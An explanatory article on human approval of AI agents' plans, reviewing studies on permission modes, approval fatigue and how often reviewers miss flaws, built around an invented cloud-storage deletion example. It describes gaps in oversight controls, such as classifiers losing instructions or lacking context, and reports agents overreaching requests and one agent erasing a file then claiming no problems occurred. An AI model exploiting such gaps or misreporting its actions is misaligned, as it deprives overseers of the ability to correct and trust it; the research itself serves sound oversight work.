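# Human approval of AI agents' plans before execution, and how the presentation of a plan affects the decision

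## What it means to approve an agent's plan before it acts

Plan approval is a form of human oversight in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system writes down what it intends to do and a person accepts, edits or rejects the plan before the system acts. It applies to AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools to take actions such as editing files, sending messages or spending money. Several developers of coding agents have built the procedure into their products. Its appeal is that a reviewer can stop a mistake before the agent makes it. Whether the reviewer does so depends on the plan's contents and wording, the reviewer's knowledge and what the agent does after approval.

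### From request to execution

A chatbot uses a language model to answer with text, and a wrong answer does nothing until somebody acts on it. An agent runs the same kind of model in a loop with tools, so it can act itself. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines a software agent as one that autonomously plans and acts towards a user's goals by using tools and interacting with its environment, which excludes AI that only auto-completes code. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an error that would have stayed in the text of a conversation can become a deleted file or a leaked secret once the system operates real software.

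This example is invented and will be used throughout. A company pays $40,000 a month for cloud storage and asks an agent to cut the bill by 30%, or $12,000. The agent looks through the storage account and proposes two steps. It would delete 2,400 old snapshots (saved copies of a disk or database from a past date), saving $9,500 a month. It would also move the company's logs (records of what its software has done) to a cheaper class of storage, saving $3,100 a month. The total of $12,600 is 31.5% of the bill, so the plan meets the target. However, 60 of the snapshots hold the only copies of records the company is legally required to keep, and the plan does not mention this.

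*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes how plan approval works in OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. When the user asks for a plan, or the wording of the request suggests that one is needed, the main agent starts a second agent called the Planner. The Planner explores the code, considers risks and trade-offs, and writes a file with seven parts: the aim, its background, the files to change, the files to add, the steps in order, how to check the result, and what could go wrong. The main agent shows this file to the user, who either approves it or sends it back with comments. After approval, the main agent works through the steps with full access to its tools.

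The Planner in this design receives only tools for reading, so it cannot change files before the user has decided on the plan. In an earlier version, the agent switched itself into and out of a planning state and sometimes got stuck there. If something unexpected happens during execution, such as a failed test that reveals a deeper problem, the agent can call the Planner again for a revised plan. As Bui describes it, the agent itself has to recognise when the approved plan no longer fits.

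xAI's *Plan Mode* documents a similar arrangement in another company's coding tool. It recommends planning for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, and advises users to skip it for renames and obvious bug fixes.

### What a click on "approve" permits

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a current product that lets users approve a plan before the agent acts. According to Anthropic's documentation, it has a plan mode in which the underlying language model, Claude, reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan, while the software ordinarily blocks edits to the source code. When the plan is ready, the user sees a prompt with three answers, two of which accept it. The user can also edit the plan in a text editor before Claude proceeds.

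Accepting the plan ends plan mode and moves the session into a different permission mode, which determines what Claude may do without asking. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, an earlier edition of the same documentation, lists what runs without a prompt in each mode. The most permissive answer depends on how the user started the session and what their organisation allows, so there are five possibilities.

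| Answer to the plan | Mode that follows | What then runs without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, and use auto mode | Auto | Everything, subject to automated checks |
| Yes, auto-accept edits (where auto mode is unavailable) | Accept edits | Reading, file edits and common file commands, including deletion, inside the working folder |
| Yes, and switch to bypass permissions (where the user enabled this at the start) | Bypass permissions | Nearly everything |
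| Yes, manually approve edits | Manual | Reading only |
| No, keep planning | Plan | Reading, plus commands that pass an automated check where auto mode is available |

The click therefore authorises kinds of action rather than the specific steps in the plan. In accept-edits mode, Claude can change almost any file in the working folder without asking, whether or not the plan named it. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, warns that approving a plan "is not blanket permission for any method" and tells readers to keep the permission mode they meant to be in. The advice is sound, but the software enforces the mode, not the user's understanding of what the plan implied. Shift+Tab normally takes the user out of plan mode, but at the approval prompt it approves the plan, so a user who wants to leave without approving must press Esc first.

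Auto mode replaces the person's review with that of a classifier, a second AI model that checks actions before they run. Interactive sessions in recent versions start in this mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen another. By default the classifier blocks mass deletion on cloud storage and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, so clicking "approve" might not be enough to delete the 2,400 snapshots. But a user can clear many such blocks with a message that names the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, and an engineer who doesn't know about the sixty records has no reason not to send that message. The classifier may also lack information about the records, because Anthropic strips tool results from the requests that Claude Code itself sends for review, to protect against hostile text. This would remove a legal-retention label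 in a listing of snapshots. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs on.

### Other points at which a person can intervene

Reviewing a plan is one of several ways to oversee an agent. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and sorted what they did into four forms of oversight. Developers set limits beforehand (a priori control), work out a plan with the agent (co-planning), watch it while it runs (real-time monitoring) and check the result afterwards (post hoc review). Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviewers asked about oversight before, during and after a run, in that order, so the four categories partly reflect the structure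 of the interview. The study is useful as an account of what people in well-resourced firms do, but it did not measure how many mistakes each form of oversight catches.

A priori control means the instructions and settings that the developer puts in place before handing over a task. One participant kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Such a rule would have protected the sixty records if somebody had foreseen the danger and marked the snapshots. Participants still felt they had little control over how an agent worked, partly because most relied on the prompt for each task and neglected the standing instructions.

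In co-planning, a person drafts and questions a plan with the agent and breaks a large task into small pieces. Plan approval is the decision at the end of this process. The developers planned this way because settling a design early takes less work than changing code later. Some of them wrote fragments of the solution themselves when the agent's drafts repeatedly failed to reflect what they wanted.

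Participants rarely watched the agent while it worked. Most never looked through its reasoning, and the researchers suspect that this seemed unnecessary because the tasks were small. One developer tried to redirect an agent in the middle of a run but could not get it back on track, and had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Participants talked most about reviewing the work afterwards, which includes reading the changed code and running tests. This suits software well because programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file.

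The four forms do not include per-action approval, in which a person decides on a single action just before the agent takes it. Claude Code's Manual mode works this way. The reviewer sees the actual command, which is more exact than a description in a plan, but sees it without the surrounding steps. The reviewer may also face so many requests that their attention declines, a problem known as approval fatigue.

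Of these controls, only plan approval lets a person refuse a specific course of action as a whole before any harm is done. In the storage example, if the agent asks before deleting each snapshot, the reviewer may not notice a suspicious name until the 900th request, when 899 snapshots are already gone. Someone watching the run can stop it after the first losses, while someone reviewing it the next morning can only report them. A standing rule can prevent the losses, but its author has to write it before knowing what the agent will propose.

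That advantage assumes that planning is harmless. OpenDev ensures this by withholding the tools for writing. Claude Code runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) during planning, and depending on the session, a classifier reviews them, the user does, or neither does. They go unreviewed in terminal sessions where the user has made bypass permissions available, and these sessions also don't block edits before approval.

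### When approval is oversight

Clicking "approve" records a decision whether or not the reviewer has considered the plan carefully. Approval amounts to oversight when the plan contains the facts that matter, the reviewer can judge them, the reviewer bases that judgement on more than the agent's account, and the agent must obey a refusal.

The storage plan fails at the outset because it omits the fact that should decide whether to approve it. By Soldani's checklist, a plan is ready for approval when it identifies the intended outcome and what it excludes, the inputs and authoritative sources, every file or system that will change, the ordered steps, the decisions still open to people, the tests or other evidence for each result, the effects outside the system, and a route to recovery. An accurate recovery entry would have shown that deleted snapshots with no other copy cannot be restored,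 which might have prompted the right question. But an agent that never looked up the retention rules could fill in all eight items and still leave out the sixty records.

Suppose instead that the agent attaches the identifiers, contents and dates of all 2,400 snapshots. An infrastructure engineer may still be unable to tell which records the law protects, while a colleague in the legal department could pick them out in an afternoon. Reviewers of technical plans often lack the knowledge to judge what they are shown. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that with an unfamiliar software library, "I usually will have to trust the model."

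Asking the agent whether the deletions are safe does not help much, because the answer comes from the same source as the plan. The reviewer can get information that the agent did not select by checking the company's retention register or phoning the person who keeps it. Another participant in the interviews gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement gives some protection against a random slip, but little against an omission that both agents would make, such as failing to consult a register that neither can open. The reviewer needs to independently verify only the claims that the decision depends on.

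A refusal also has to be enforced. Chen and colleagues distinguish the action a model selects from the permission the system ultimately exercises, and a refusal that reaches the model without removing the permission is closer to a request. Partial refusals are harder to enforce. A reviewer might approve the plan but tell Claude in the conversation to leave the snapshots alone. In auto mode, the classifier treats this instruction as a reason to block matching actions. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check to find the instruction, and Anthropic warns that it can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation. For a guarantee, the company recommends a deny rule, a setting that blocks the action in every mode. Agents may also depart from approved plans, so a binding decision needs some check on execution too.

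### The two approval rates

Two rates measure how well a reviewer separates bad plans, which should be rejected, from acceptable ones. The unsafe approval rate is the share of bad plans that the reviewer approves, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of acceptable plans approved. A good reviewer keeps the unsafe rate low and the legitimate rate high.

If 10 of 100 plans deserve rejection, a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect unsafe approval rate of 0%, but also blocks the 90 acceptable plans, so the agent can do nothing. A reviewer who approves everything has unsafe and legitimate approval rates of 100% and still decides 90 of the 100 cases correctly, so simple accuracy can be high when bad plans are rare, even if the reviewer pays no attention. A more useful reviewer might approve 2 of the 10 bad plans and 81 of the 90 acceptable ones, for an unsafe approval rate of 20%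 and a legitimate approval rate of 90%. Anyone who approves a fixed share of plans without reading them will, on average, have the same figure for both rates, so a reviewer shows discernment only to the extent that the legitimate rate exceeds the unsafe one.

A rejection rate alone doesn't show how well reviewers tell good plans from bad ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests, and takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. The figures fit that reading, but the company also notes that most permission requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Users may also reject a safe plan because it solves the wrong problem. If *b* is the share of plans that deserve rejection, *U* the unsafe approval rate and *L* the legitimate approval rate, the overall share of rejections is *b*(1 − *U*) + (1 −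 *b*)(1 − *L*). A flawless reviewer would reject 39% of plans if 39% were bad, but a reviewer who rejected 39% at random, with both approval rates at 61%, would have the same rejection rate.

Reviewers can also edit a plan before approving it, which complicates the count. The simplest approach is to score the version they finally approve. In the storage case, editing the plan would be by far the best choice. If every snapshot costs about the same to keep, keeping the sixty protected ones reduces the savings by roughly $240 a month, to about $12,360, which is still more than the $12,000 the company asked for.

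## Deciding how much detail to ask for and how often to ask

A reviewer can save the sixty protected snapshots only if the plan is detailed enough to reveal the problem and short enough that the reviewer reads that far. Granularity is the level of detail at which a plan divides the work into steps. A coarse plan can hide a harmful choice, while a fine one may be longer than a person will read. Deciding how often the agent should stop and ask involves a similar trade-off, because each request uses some of the reviewer's attention.

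### One step at three levels of detail

The first step of the storage plan could be written as a one-line goal: "Cut costs by deleting old snapshots." A reviewer could object to this aim, perhaps because auditors have asked the company to keep all its backups until the end of the year. But the reviewer could not tell from this line how old a snapshot must be to be deleted, how many would be deleted, or whether anyone could recover them.

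As a list of steps with quantities, it might read:

1. Find every snapshot that is more than 180 days old and that no running server uses (2,400 snapshots).
2. Delete them.
3. Compare next month's bill with this month's (expected saving: $9,500).

Now the reviewer can spot a badly chosen age limit or an implausible number. They can also object to the order of the steps, since the only check comes after the deletion and measures money rather than lost data. A reviewer who knows that the company keeps certain records for seven years may ask why age and use are the only criteria for deletion.

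The exact commands, written here for an imaginary tool called `snapctl`, would be:

```
snapctl list --older-than 180d --unattached > old.txt
snapctl delete --from old.txt --skip-trash
```

An engineer who knows the tool would notice `--skip-trash`, which destroys the snapshots at once instead of keeping them recoverable for 30 days. The word "delete" in the list of steps could mean either. Exact commands also expose mistakes such as 18 days instead of 180. But few other people can read the commands, and checking the 2,400 identifiers in `old.txt` would take three hours and twenty minutes at five seconds each.

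The reviewer can't see the sixty records at any of the three levels. An identifier such as `snap-0c41` doesn't show what a snapshot holds, so describing the deletion more precisely gives the reviewer no further information about the records. Dividing the step by its consequences would help more. Suppose the reviewer asks the agent to separate snapshots that have another copy elsewhere from those that don't, and the agent finds 2,200 with a copy and 200 without. The sixty are among the 200. The plan is now one line longer, and the reviewer has 200 snapshots to look into instead of 2,400.

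### Legibility is not the same as brevity or simplicity

Legibility is how easily a reviewer can work out from a plan what the agent would do and what would result, so it depends on the reader as well as the text. An engineer who uses the tool every day can easily read the two commands above, but they mean almost nothing to the lawyer who knows which records matter.

The length of a command is a poor guide to how easily a user can tell what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 31 of them, a contributing cause was an approval prompt that didn't let the user see what the command would do. The command `python3 setup.py` is short and looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. A command can also be long and hard to read when the change is small.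 When the researchers asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file, it requested approval for a dense line of shell code that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result.

Simplifying a plan can make it false. "Delete unused snapshots" is easier to read than the commands, but it's wrong if the company relies on sixty of those snapshots to meet its legal duties. Software that translates technical operations into plain words can introduce the same kind of error. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, used a language model to label an agent's tools by their everyday consequences, such as deleting something or spending money. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the instructions, the model's labels for what a tool does matched those of human annotators exactly in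 69% of cases and agreed on the main action in 90%. Yan then simulated a ban on each type of action, and the software failed to stop 14% of the tools that the ban should have covered. The test set deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rate on everyday tools may be lower. Still, a reviewer who sees only the plain label can't tell when it's wrong. A safer layout gives the consequence in plain words and lets the reviewer check the exact command.

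### What plans contain and what a reviewer needs

Some developers save their agents' plans alongside their code. In *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) searched 36,710 GitHub projects in May 2026, looking in folders associated with three coding tools, and found 85 plan files in ten projects. The plans ran from 116 to 5,227 words, with an average of 876. At 240 words a minute, the average plan takes under four minutes to read and the longest about 22, not including time spent checking it.

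The researchers sorted the plans' recurring sections into nine kinds of content. Steps appeared in 54 files, the files or locations to change in 46, and tests in 40. The other kinds included software architecture, project background and design constraints. None of the nine is devoted to assumptions, risks or what cannot be undone, though a plan may have mentioned a risk in passing or under a heading too rare for the researchers to classify.

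The sample is also lopsided, since one Salesforce project supplied 66 of the 85 files and a single developer contributed 64 of those. The files don't show whether anyone read them before the agent started work. They are evidence of what a few developers' plans look like, but not of how often plans in general leave out risks.

Abubakar and colleagues propose steps, locations and tests as the minimum for a usable plan. That minimum suits an agent carrying out the plan, but a reviewer deciding whether to approve it also needs to know which effects could not be undone and what the plan assumes. For the storage example, all five items fit into a few lines.

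| Content | What the reviewer can ask | Entry in the storage plan |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Is this a sensible method, in a sensible order? | List snapshots over 180 days old, delete them, compare bills |
| Things affected | Does the list include anything it shouldn't? | 2,400 snapshots: 2,200 with another copy, 200 without |
| What cannot be undone | Where would a mistake be permanent? | Deletion of the 200, because the command skips the trash |
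| Assumptions | What should I check elsewhere? | The company has no duty to keep the 200 (not checked) |
| Check of success | How would we notice a failure? | The bill falls by $9,500, and every record on the retention register still opens |

Soldani's eight-item checklist covers most of this but has no separate entry for assumptions. In this example, that entry is the most likely to save the records, because a reviewer who reads "not checked" will consult the retention register. However, an agent can declare only the assumptions it has recognised. If the entry is missing, the reviewer can ask the agent what it has assumed about whether anyone still needs the snapshots.

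### One decision in advance or many along the way

Approving a whole plan lets the reviewer see how its parts combine. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that individually permitted actions can add up to a result that nobody would permit. For example, two snapshots might each be the other's only backup. A request to delete either one looks safe, and the reviewer can see the danger only when both deletions are on the same list. The advantage of per-action approval is that it happens later, when the agent may have learned something since it wrote the plan. But Zhu and Cai warn that approval prompts can be too frequent or too technical, or can arrive after the decision that mattered.

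Yan's main experiment tested whether people do better when they decide in advance. The advance decisions were general rules rather than approvals of a particular plan, so the experiment bears only indirectly on plan approval. Yan recruited 113 US residents who did not work in software and asked each of them to supervise an AI assistant through the same simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and the arrangements afterwards. The user's request called for 11 of them. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond the request and included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

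One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. Another 44 decided only on the ten actions that an AI model referred to them. The remaining 35 set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five of the 18 actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically for this group.

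The people who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and approved 94.1% of the required actions. If all overreach deserves rejection, their unsafe approval rate was about 40% and their legitimate approval rate was 94%. The group with advance rules blocked 39.6% of its overreach actions (97 of 245). After adjusting for differences between actions and the order in which they appeared, Yan estimates that advance rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rules group also blocked less than the group with the AI model, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

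Of the 140 rules that participants wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow", so most left the decision for later. The "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions, and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The "ask" rules sent the other 199 back to the participants, who approved 133 of them (66.8%). People who decided on every action approved only 40.3% of the overreach they saw. Even if the 15 actions let through by "allow" rules had been blocked, the rules group would have blocked only 112 of 245 overreach actions (45.7%), so its weaker protection came mostly from people approving actions when asked.

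The experiment doesn't show why people who had written rules said yes more often. They may have felt that they had already dealt with the danger, or taken a request that followed their rule as a sign that the system was working, but both explanations are guesses. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because this group answered an average of 10.9 requests, compared with 18 in the group that decided on every request.

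Choosing "ask" was understandable, since participants didn't know what was coming and three of the four categories mixed wanted and unwanted actions. But both actions in the private information category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking any wanted action. Even there, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Participants in all three groups rated their sense of control highly, so the ratings did not reveal the weaker protection. The rules also did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

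These numbers have several limitations. Participants had no money or data at risk, and each spent only about two minutes on the decisions. Yan assigned later recruits only to the rules group, although the gap was larger, at 25 points, among the 94 participants recruited before that change. Overreach may also be harmless. Many travellers would welcome a call to the airport to confirm their flight, for example, and all 31 people whose rules referred that action to them approved it.

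For plan approval, the main lesson is the risk of putting decisions off. A line such as "I will check with you before deleting anything important" reassures the reviewer but, like an "ask" rule, leaves the choice until later, when the reviewer may approve without much thought. If the plan names the 200 snapshots, the reviewer can decide about them while reviewing the plan.

### When asking about everything makes things worse

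A reviewer's attention also has to last. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats it as a limited budget and calculates how often an agent should ask if the reviewer tires. In this model, software gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold run automatically, and the reviewer sees the rest. The chance that the reviewer correctly stops a dangerous action at the ℓ-th request is

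*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)),

where *C* is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With *C* = 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one. By the 65th request the reviewer catches only 20% of dangerous actions, and reliability stays there.

A dangerous action can therefore get through because the software runs it without asking or because the tired reviewer approves it. If *D* is the number of dangerous actions and *M* the number that run without a request, the expected share that gets through is [*M* + Σ(1 − *r*(ℓ))] / *D*, where the sum covers the dangerous actions that reach the reviewer. Lowering the threshold reduces *M* but gives the reviewer more requests, which makes the sum larger. Turan ran this calculation on 125 coding-agent actions, weighted towards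 hard cases.

| Requests before the reviewer tires (*C*) | Safest share of actions to ask about | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, asking about every action is never the safest policy, though the best policy still asks about roughly two-thirds of them. The benefit of asking less often depends on how well the software can identify actions that are safe to run without approval. Even the most tired reviewer in the model catches a fifth of dangerous actions, so skipping requests at random would, on average, let more dangerous actions through.

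The result comes from a simulation, and Turan did not test it on human reviewers. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption. One person also judged what counted as dangerous. When a language model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

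Yan's data suggest that the model overestimates how well a fresh reviewer performs. With *C* = 25, it predicts that somebody answering 18 requests will make no mistakes, but Yan's participants approved 40% of the overreach under those conditions. Cutting the number of requests may preserve attention, but it doesn't give the reviewer the knowledge or the motive to refuse. The same budget presumably applies to the lines of a plan, so 2,200 harmless identifiers may use up the attention needed for the other 200, though Turan did not model this.

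### What developers report about their own approvals

Surveys suggest that developers approve many actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 about seven types of action. 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for using the internet or connected services, at 36%.

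Developers who reviewed agents' code carefully were not much more careful when approving agents' actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers can reread changed code the next day, but when asked to approve an action they have to predict what it will do, in the middle of other work. People who inspected diffs, which show code changes line by line, did report reviewing four types of action more closely, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives the developer something concrete to check, which supports using plans that list exactly what will change.

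Of the respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The association remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. It doesn't show that awareness causes carelessness, and some of these approvals were probably reasonable, since a familiar and harmless command may not need close review.

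For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that careful checking defeats the purpose of an agent "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". The survey answers are self-reported, and the researchers suspect that the true share who have become less careful is higher.

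These habits make past approvals poor evidence of what a person wants. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated clicks on "allow" may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so a tool shouldn't treat them as permission for similar future actions. Still, 76.6% of respondents took more care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and interviewees considered whether they could reverse an action. One relied on backups and Git, which keeps earlier versions of files, to recover from mistakes.

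### Choosing detail by reversibility and stakes

If a person can undo an action, much of the review can wait until its effects are visible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It asks the user before allowing sensitive access, because reading a password can't be undone. In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, the system matched the usual success rate of 99% with fewer interruptions. It protects files on the user's own computer but can't recall an email or restore a snapshot deleted from a cloud service.

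By the same principle, the rule for plans is to ask for enough detail to identify every effect that would be both serious and permanent, and to let the agent describe the rest in groups. Wu and colleagues similarly recommend matching permissions to the risk of an action. The table applies the rule to both detail and timing.

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Can be undone** | A one-line goal, with review afterwards | Steps and quantities, a tested way back, and review before the changes become final |
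| **Cannot be undone** | The group of things affected and a firm limit, approved once | Each item and its contents, evidence for the assumptions, and a separate approval just before the action |

The reviewer should not rely on the agent to say which row applies. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent erased a file and immediately afterward said that no problems had occurred. Of the reports that recorded whether the user could recover, 40% involved at least some permanent loss. If nobody has tried restoring from a backup, it's safer to treat the action as permanent.

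In the storage plan, moving the logs needs only one line if the company can move them back. The reviewer can approve the 2,200 snapshots with another copy as a group once somebody has confirmed that the copies open and aren't on the list too. The 200 without a copy need individual entries and a check against the retention register. The reviewer could also ask the agent to remove `--skip-trash`, which would make the deletion reversible for 30 days. This change would delay savings of up to $9,500 by a month if the company pays for snapshots while they are in the trash, and it would protect the sixty records only if somebody checked the register before the 30 days ran out.

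## Judging whether a plan is sound: what reviewers catch and miss

A detailed plan gives reviewers something to check, but they can read it closely and still trust it when it is flawed. Few experiments have measured how well reviewers tell sound plans from flawed ones. In the most direct test, people trusted flawed plans about as often as sound ones. A later study of finished code suggests a reason. Most reviewers ran checks, but many of those checks could not have exposed the problem.

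### Six everyday plans, three of them flawed

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who worked with an AI assistant on six everyday tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant wrote a numbered plan, then turned each top-level step into one action. The tasks were simulated, so no real money moved, but participants earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result.

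The researchers let about half the participants edit the plan before the assistant carried it out, and the others had to use it unchanged. Within each half, they let some participants correct the assistant's actions one at a time. This produced four groups of 60 to 64 people.

Participants said whether they trusted that carrying out each plan could give a correct outcome. The researchers rated the plans from 1 to 5 and counted a person's trust as matching a plan's quality if the person trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one rated lower. Trust matched quality in only 3% to 27% of cases for the three flawed plans, depending on the plan and the group, compared with 75% to 97% for the three sound plans.

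The high scores on sound plans are weak evidence of good judgement, since someone who trusted every plan would have scored 100% on them. The cleanest comparison is between the two groups that could not edit, because all their members judged identical plans. The last column of the table gives the results when nobody intervened at any stage.

| Task | Researchers' rating of the plan | Participants who trusted it (two groups) | Correct results without intervention |
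|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 89%, 80% | 0% |
| Credit card | 3 | 79%, 89% | 78% |
| Television repair | 3 | 90%, 97% | 44% |
| Alarms | 5 | 94%, 97% | 95% |
| Flights | 5 | 87%, 84% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81%, 81% | 6% |

On average, these participants trusted about 87% of the flawed plans and the same share of the sound ones. They had no button for rejecting a plan, so trust is only a stand-in for approval. If we treat it as approval, these participants did not discern between flawed and sound plans. Across all four groups, the correlation between a plan's quality and people's trust in it was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. All the flawed plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, so participants had an extra reason to be careful with them.

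Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, and on average they made the sound plans worse, lowering their ratings from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. On the alarm task, the assistant produced correct results in 95% and 89% of cases for the groups that left the plan alone, but in 75% and 82% for the groups that could change it. Editing did raise the currency plan's average rating, from 2.0 to 2.3 in one group and 2.4 in the other. The figures may understate the damage, because the researchers excluded as outliers four people who each produced more than three low-quality plans.

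### How much of the result holds up

GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote the plans, so the experiment doesn't show how often current models write bad ones. It measured how people respond to a tidy plan that covers most of a request but contains a mistake. A newer model could still write such a plan, though people might respond differently to it.

A more serious difficulty is that some of what the researchers counted as flaws were hard to see from the plan alone. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan was complete as ordinary English, but it put both exchanges under one top-level step. Because the assistant performed only one action per top-level step, it made the first exchange and skipped the second. The television plan ended with a step for sending the user the reservation number, which the user had asked for. No available tool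 matched that step, and in the paper's example run, the assistant submitted the repair request twice. A reader who had not studied the tool list would have had little reason to object.

The credit card plan lacked a step for finding the full card number from its last five digits. According to the paper's appendix, the assistant could not complete the task correctly without that number, yet it got the correct result in 78% of runs without intervention. The question asked participants about the outcome, so those who trusted this plan were usually right, but they were scored as wrong. The Japan plan, by contrast, earned full marks, but the assistant usually chose the wrong itinerary when carrying it out. Participants who trusted that plan were scored as correct even though it almost always failed, and they could not have foreseen the failure from the plan's text.

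These objections apply least to the currency plan, which never produced a correct result without editing. The error was visible in the plan, which broke a rule explained in the introductory tutorial. Yet only 11% and 20% of participants in the two groups that could not edit the plan distrusted it. Participants in the two editing groups could reopen the instructions and fix the plan with a "split step" button, but only 10% and 13% of their runs succeeded.

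Many participants had probably forgotten a technical rule, so this finding is narrower than a general failure to spot bad plans. They seem to have checked whether the plan read well and covered the request, but not how the assistant would interpret it. One wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." The word "delete" in the storage plan likewise doesn't show what the assistant would do. He and colleagues' results support the conclusion that an ordinary user's trust in a complete-looking plan is weak evidence that it will work. They don't provide a reliable estimate of how many flaws reviewers miss, because that conclusion depends heavily on one plan.

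### Activity, confidence and detection

The editing figures show that people can work on a plan without finding what is wrong with it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in detail. Its 36 participants reviewed code that an agent had already written, so they were not deciding whether to approve a plan.

Each participant used a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it had an obvious defect that made the supplied tests fail. In the other two it had a silent defect, so it passed the tests but broke one of the requirements. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

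Reviewers fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable outcome. The researchers traced how far each review got before it stalled.

| What the participant did | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk that arose from the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
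| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without following this sequence. The largest drop was between the first two rows. In 23 cases, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work. In one task, the code had to total each gym member's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not have revealed this. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the total should have been zero.

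In five cases, participants found the right test and produced output that showed the defect, but did not recognise what it meant. The counts depend partly on the researchers' judgement of what each participant was trying to do. When a second researcher independently classified about a quarter of the material, the two researchers agreed 75% of the time.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the defect. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Detection ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, while average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5. On the hardest task, where the code wrongly merged back-to-back classes, one participant in 12 caught the mistake, but average confidence was 4.1.

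How fast people typed and how far they moved the cursor did not distinguish successful reviews from unsuccessful ones. Successful reviews had longer periods without typing, perhaps because people were reading or thinking. They also took longer (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), but some of that difference must be time spent repairing defects after finding them.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness better indicated whether they had caught a defect than their confidence did, but only when compared with their own usual ratings. Of the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, 10 said they had been more thorough on the one they caught. An employer therefore learns little by comparing one reviewer's thoroughness rating with another's.

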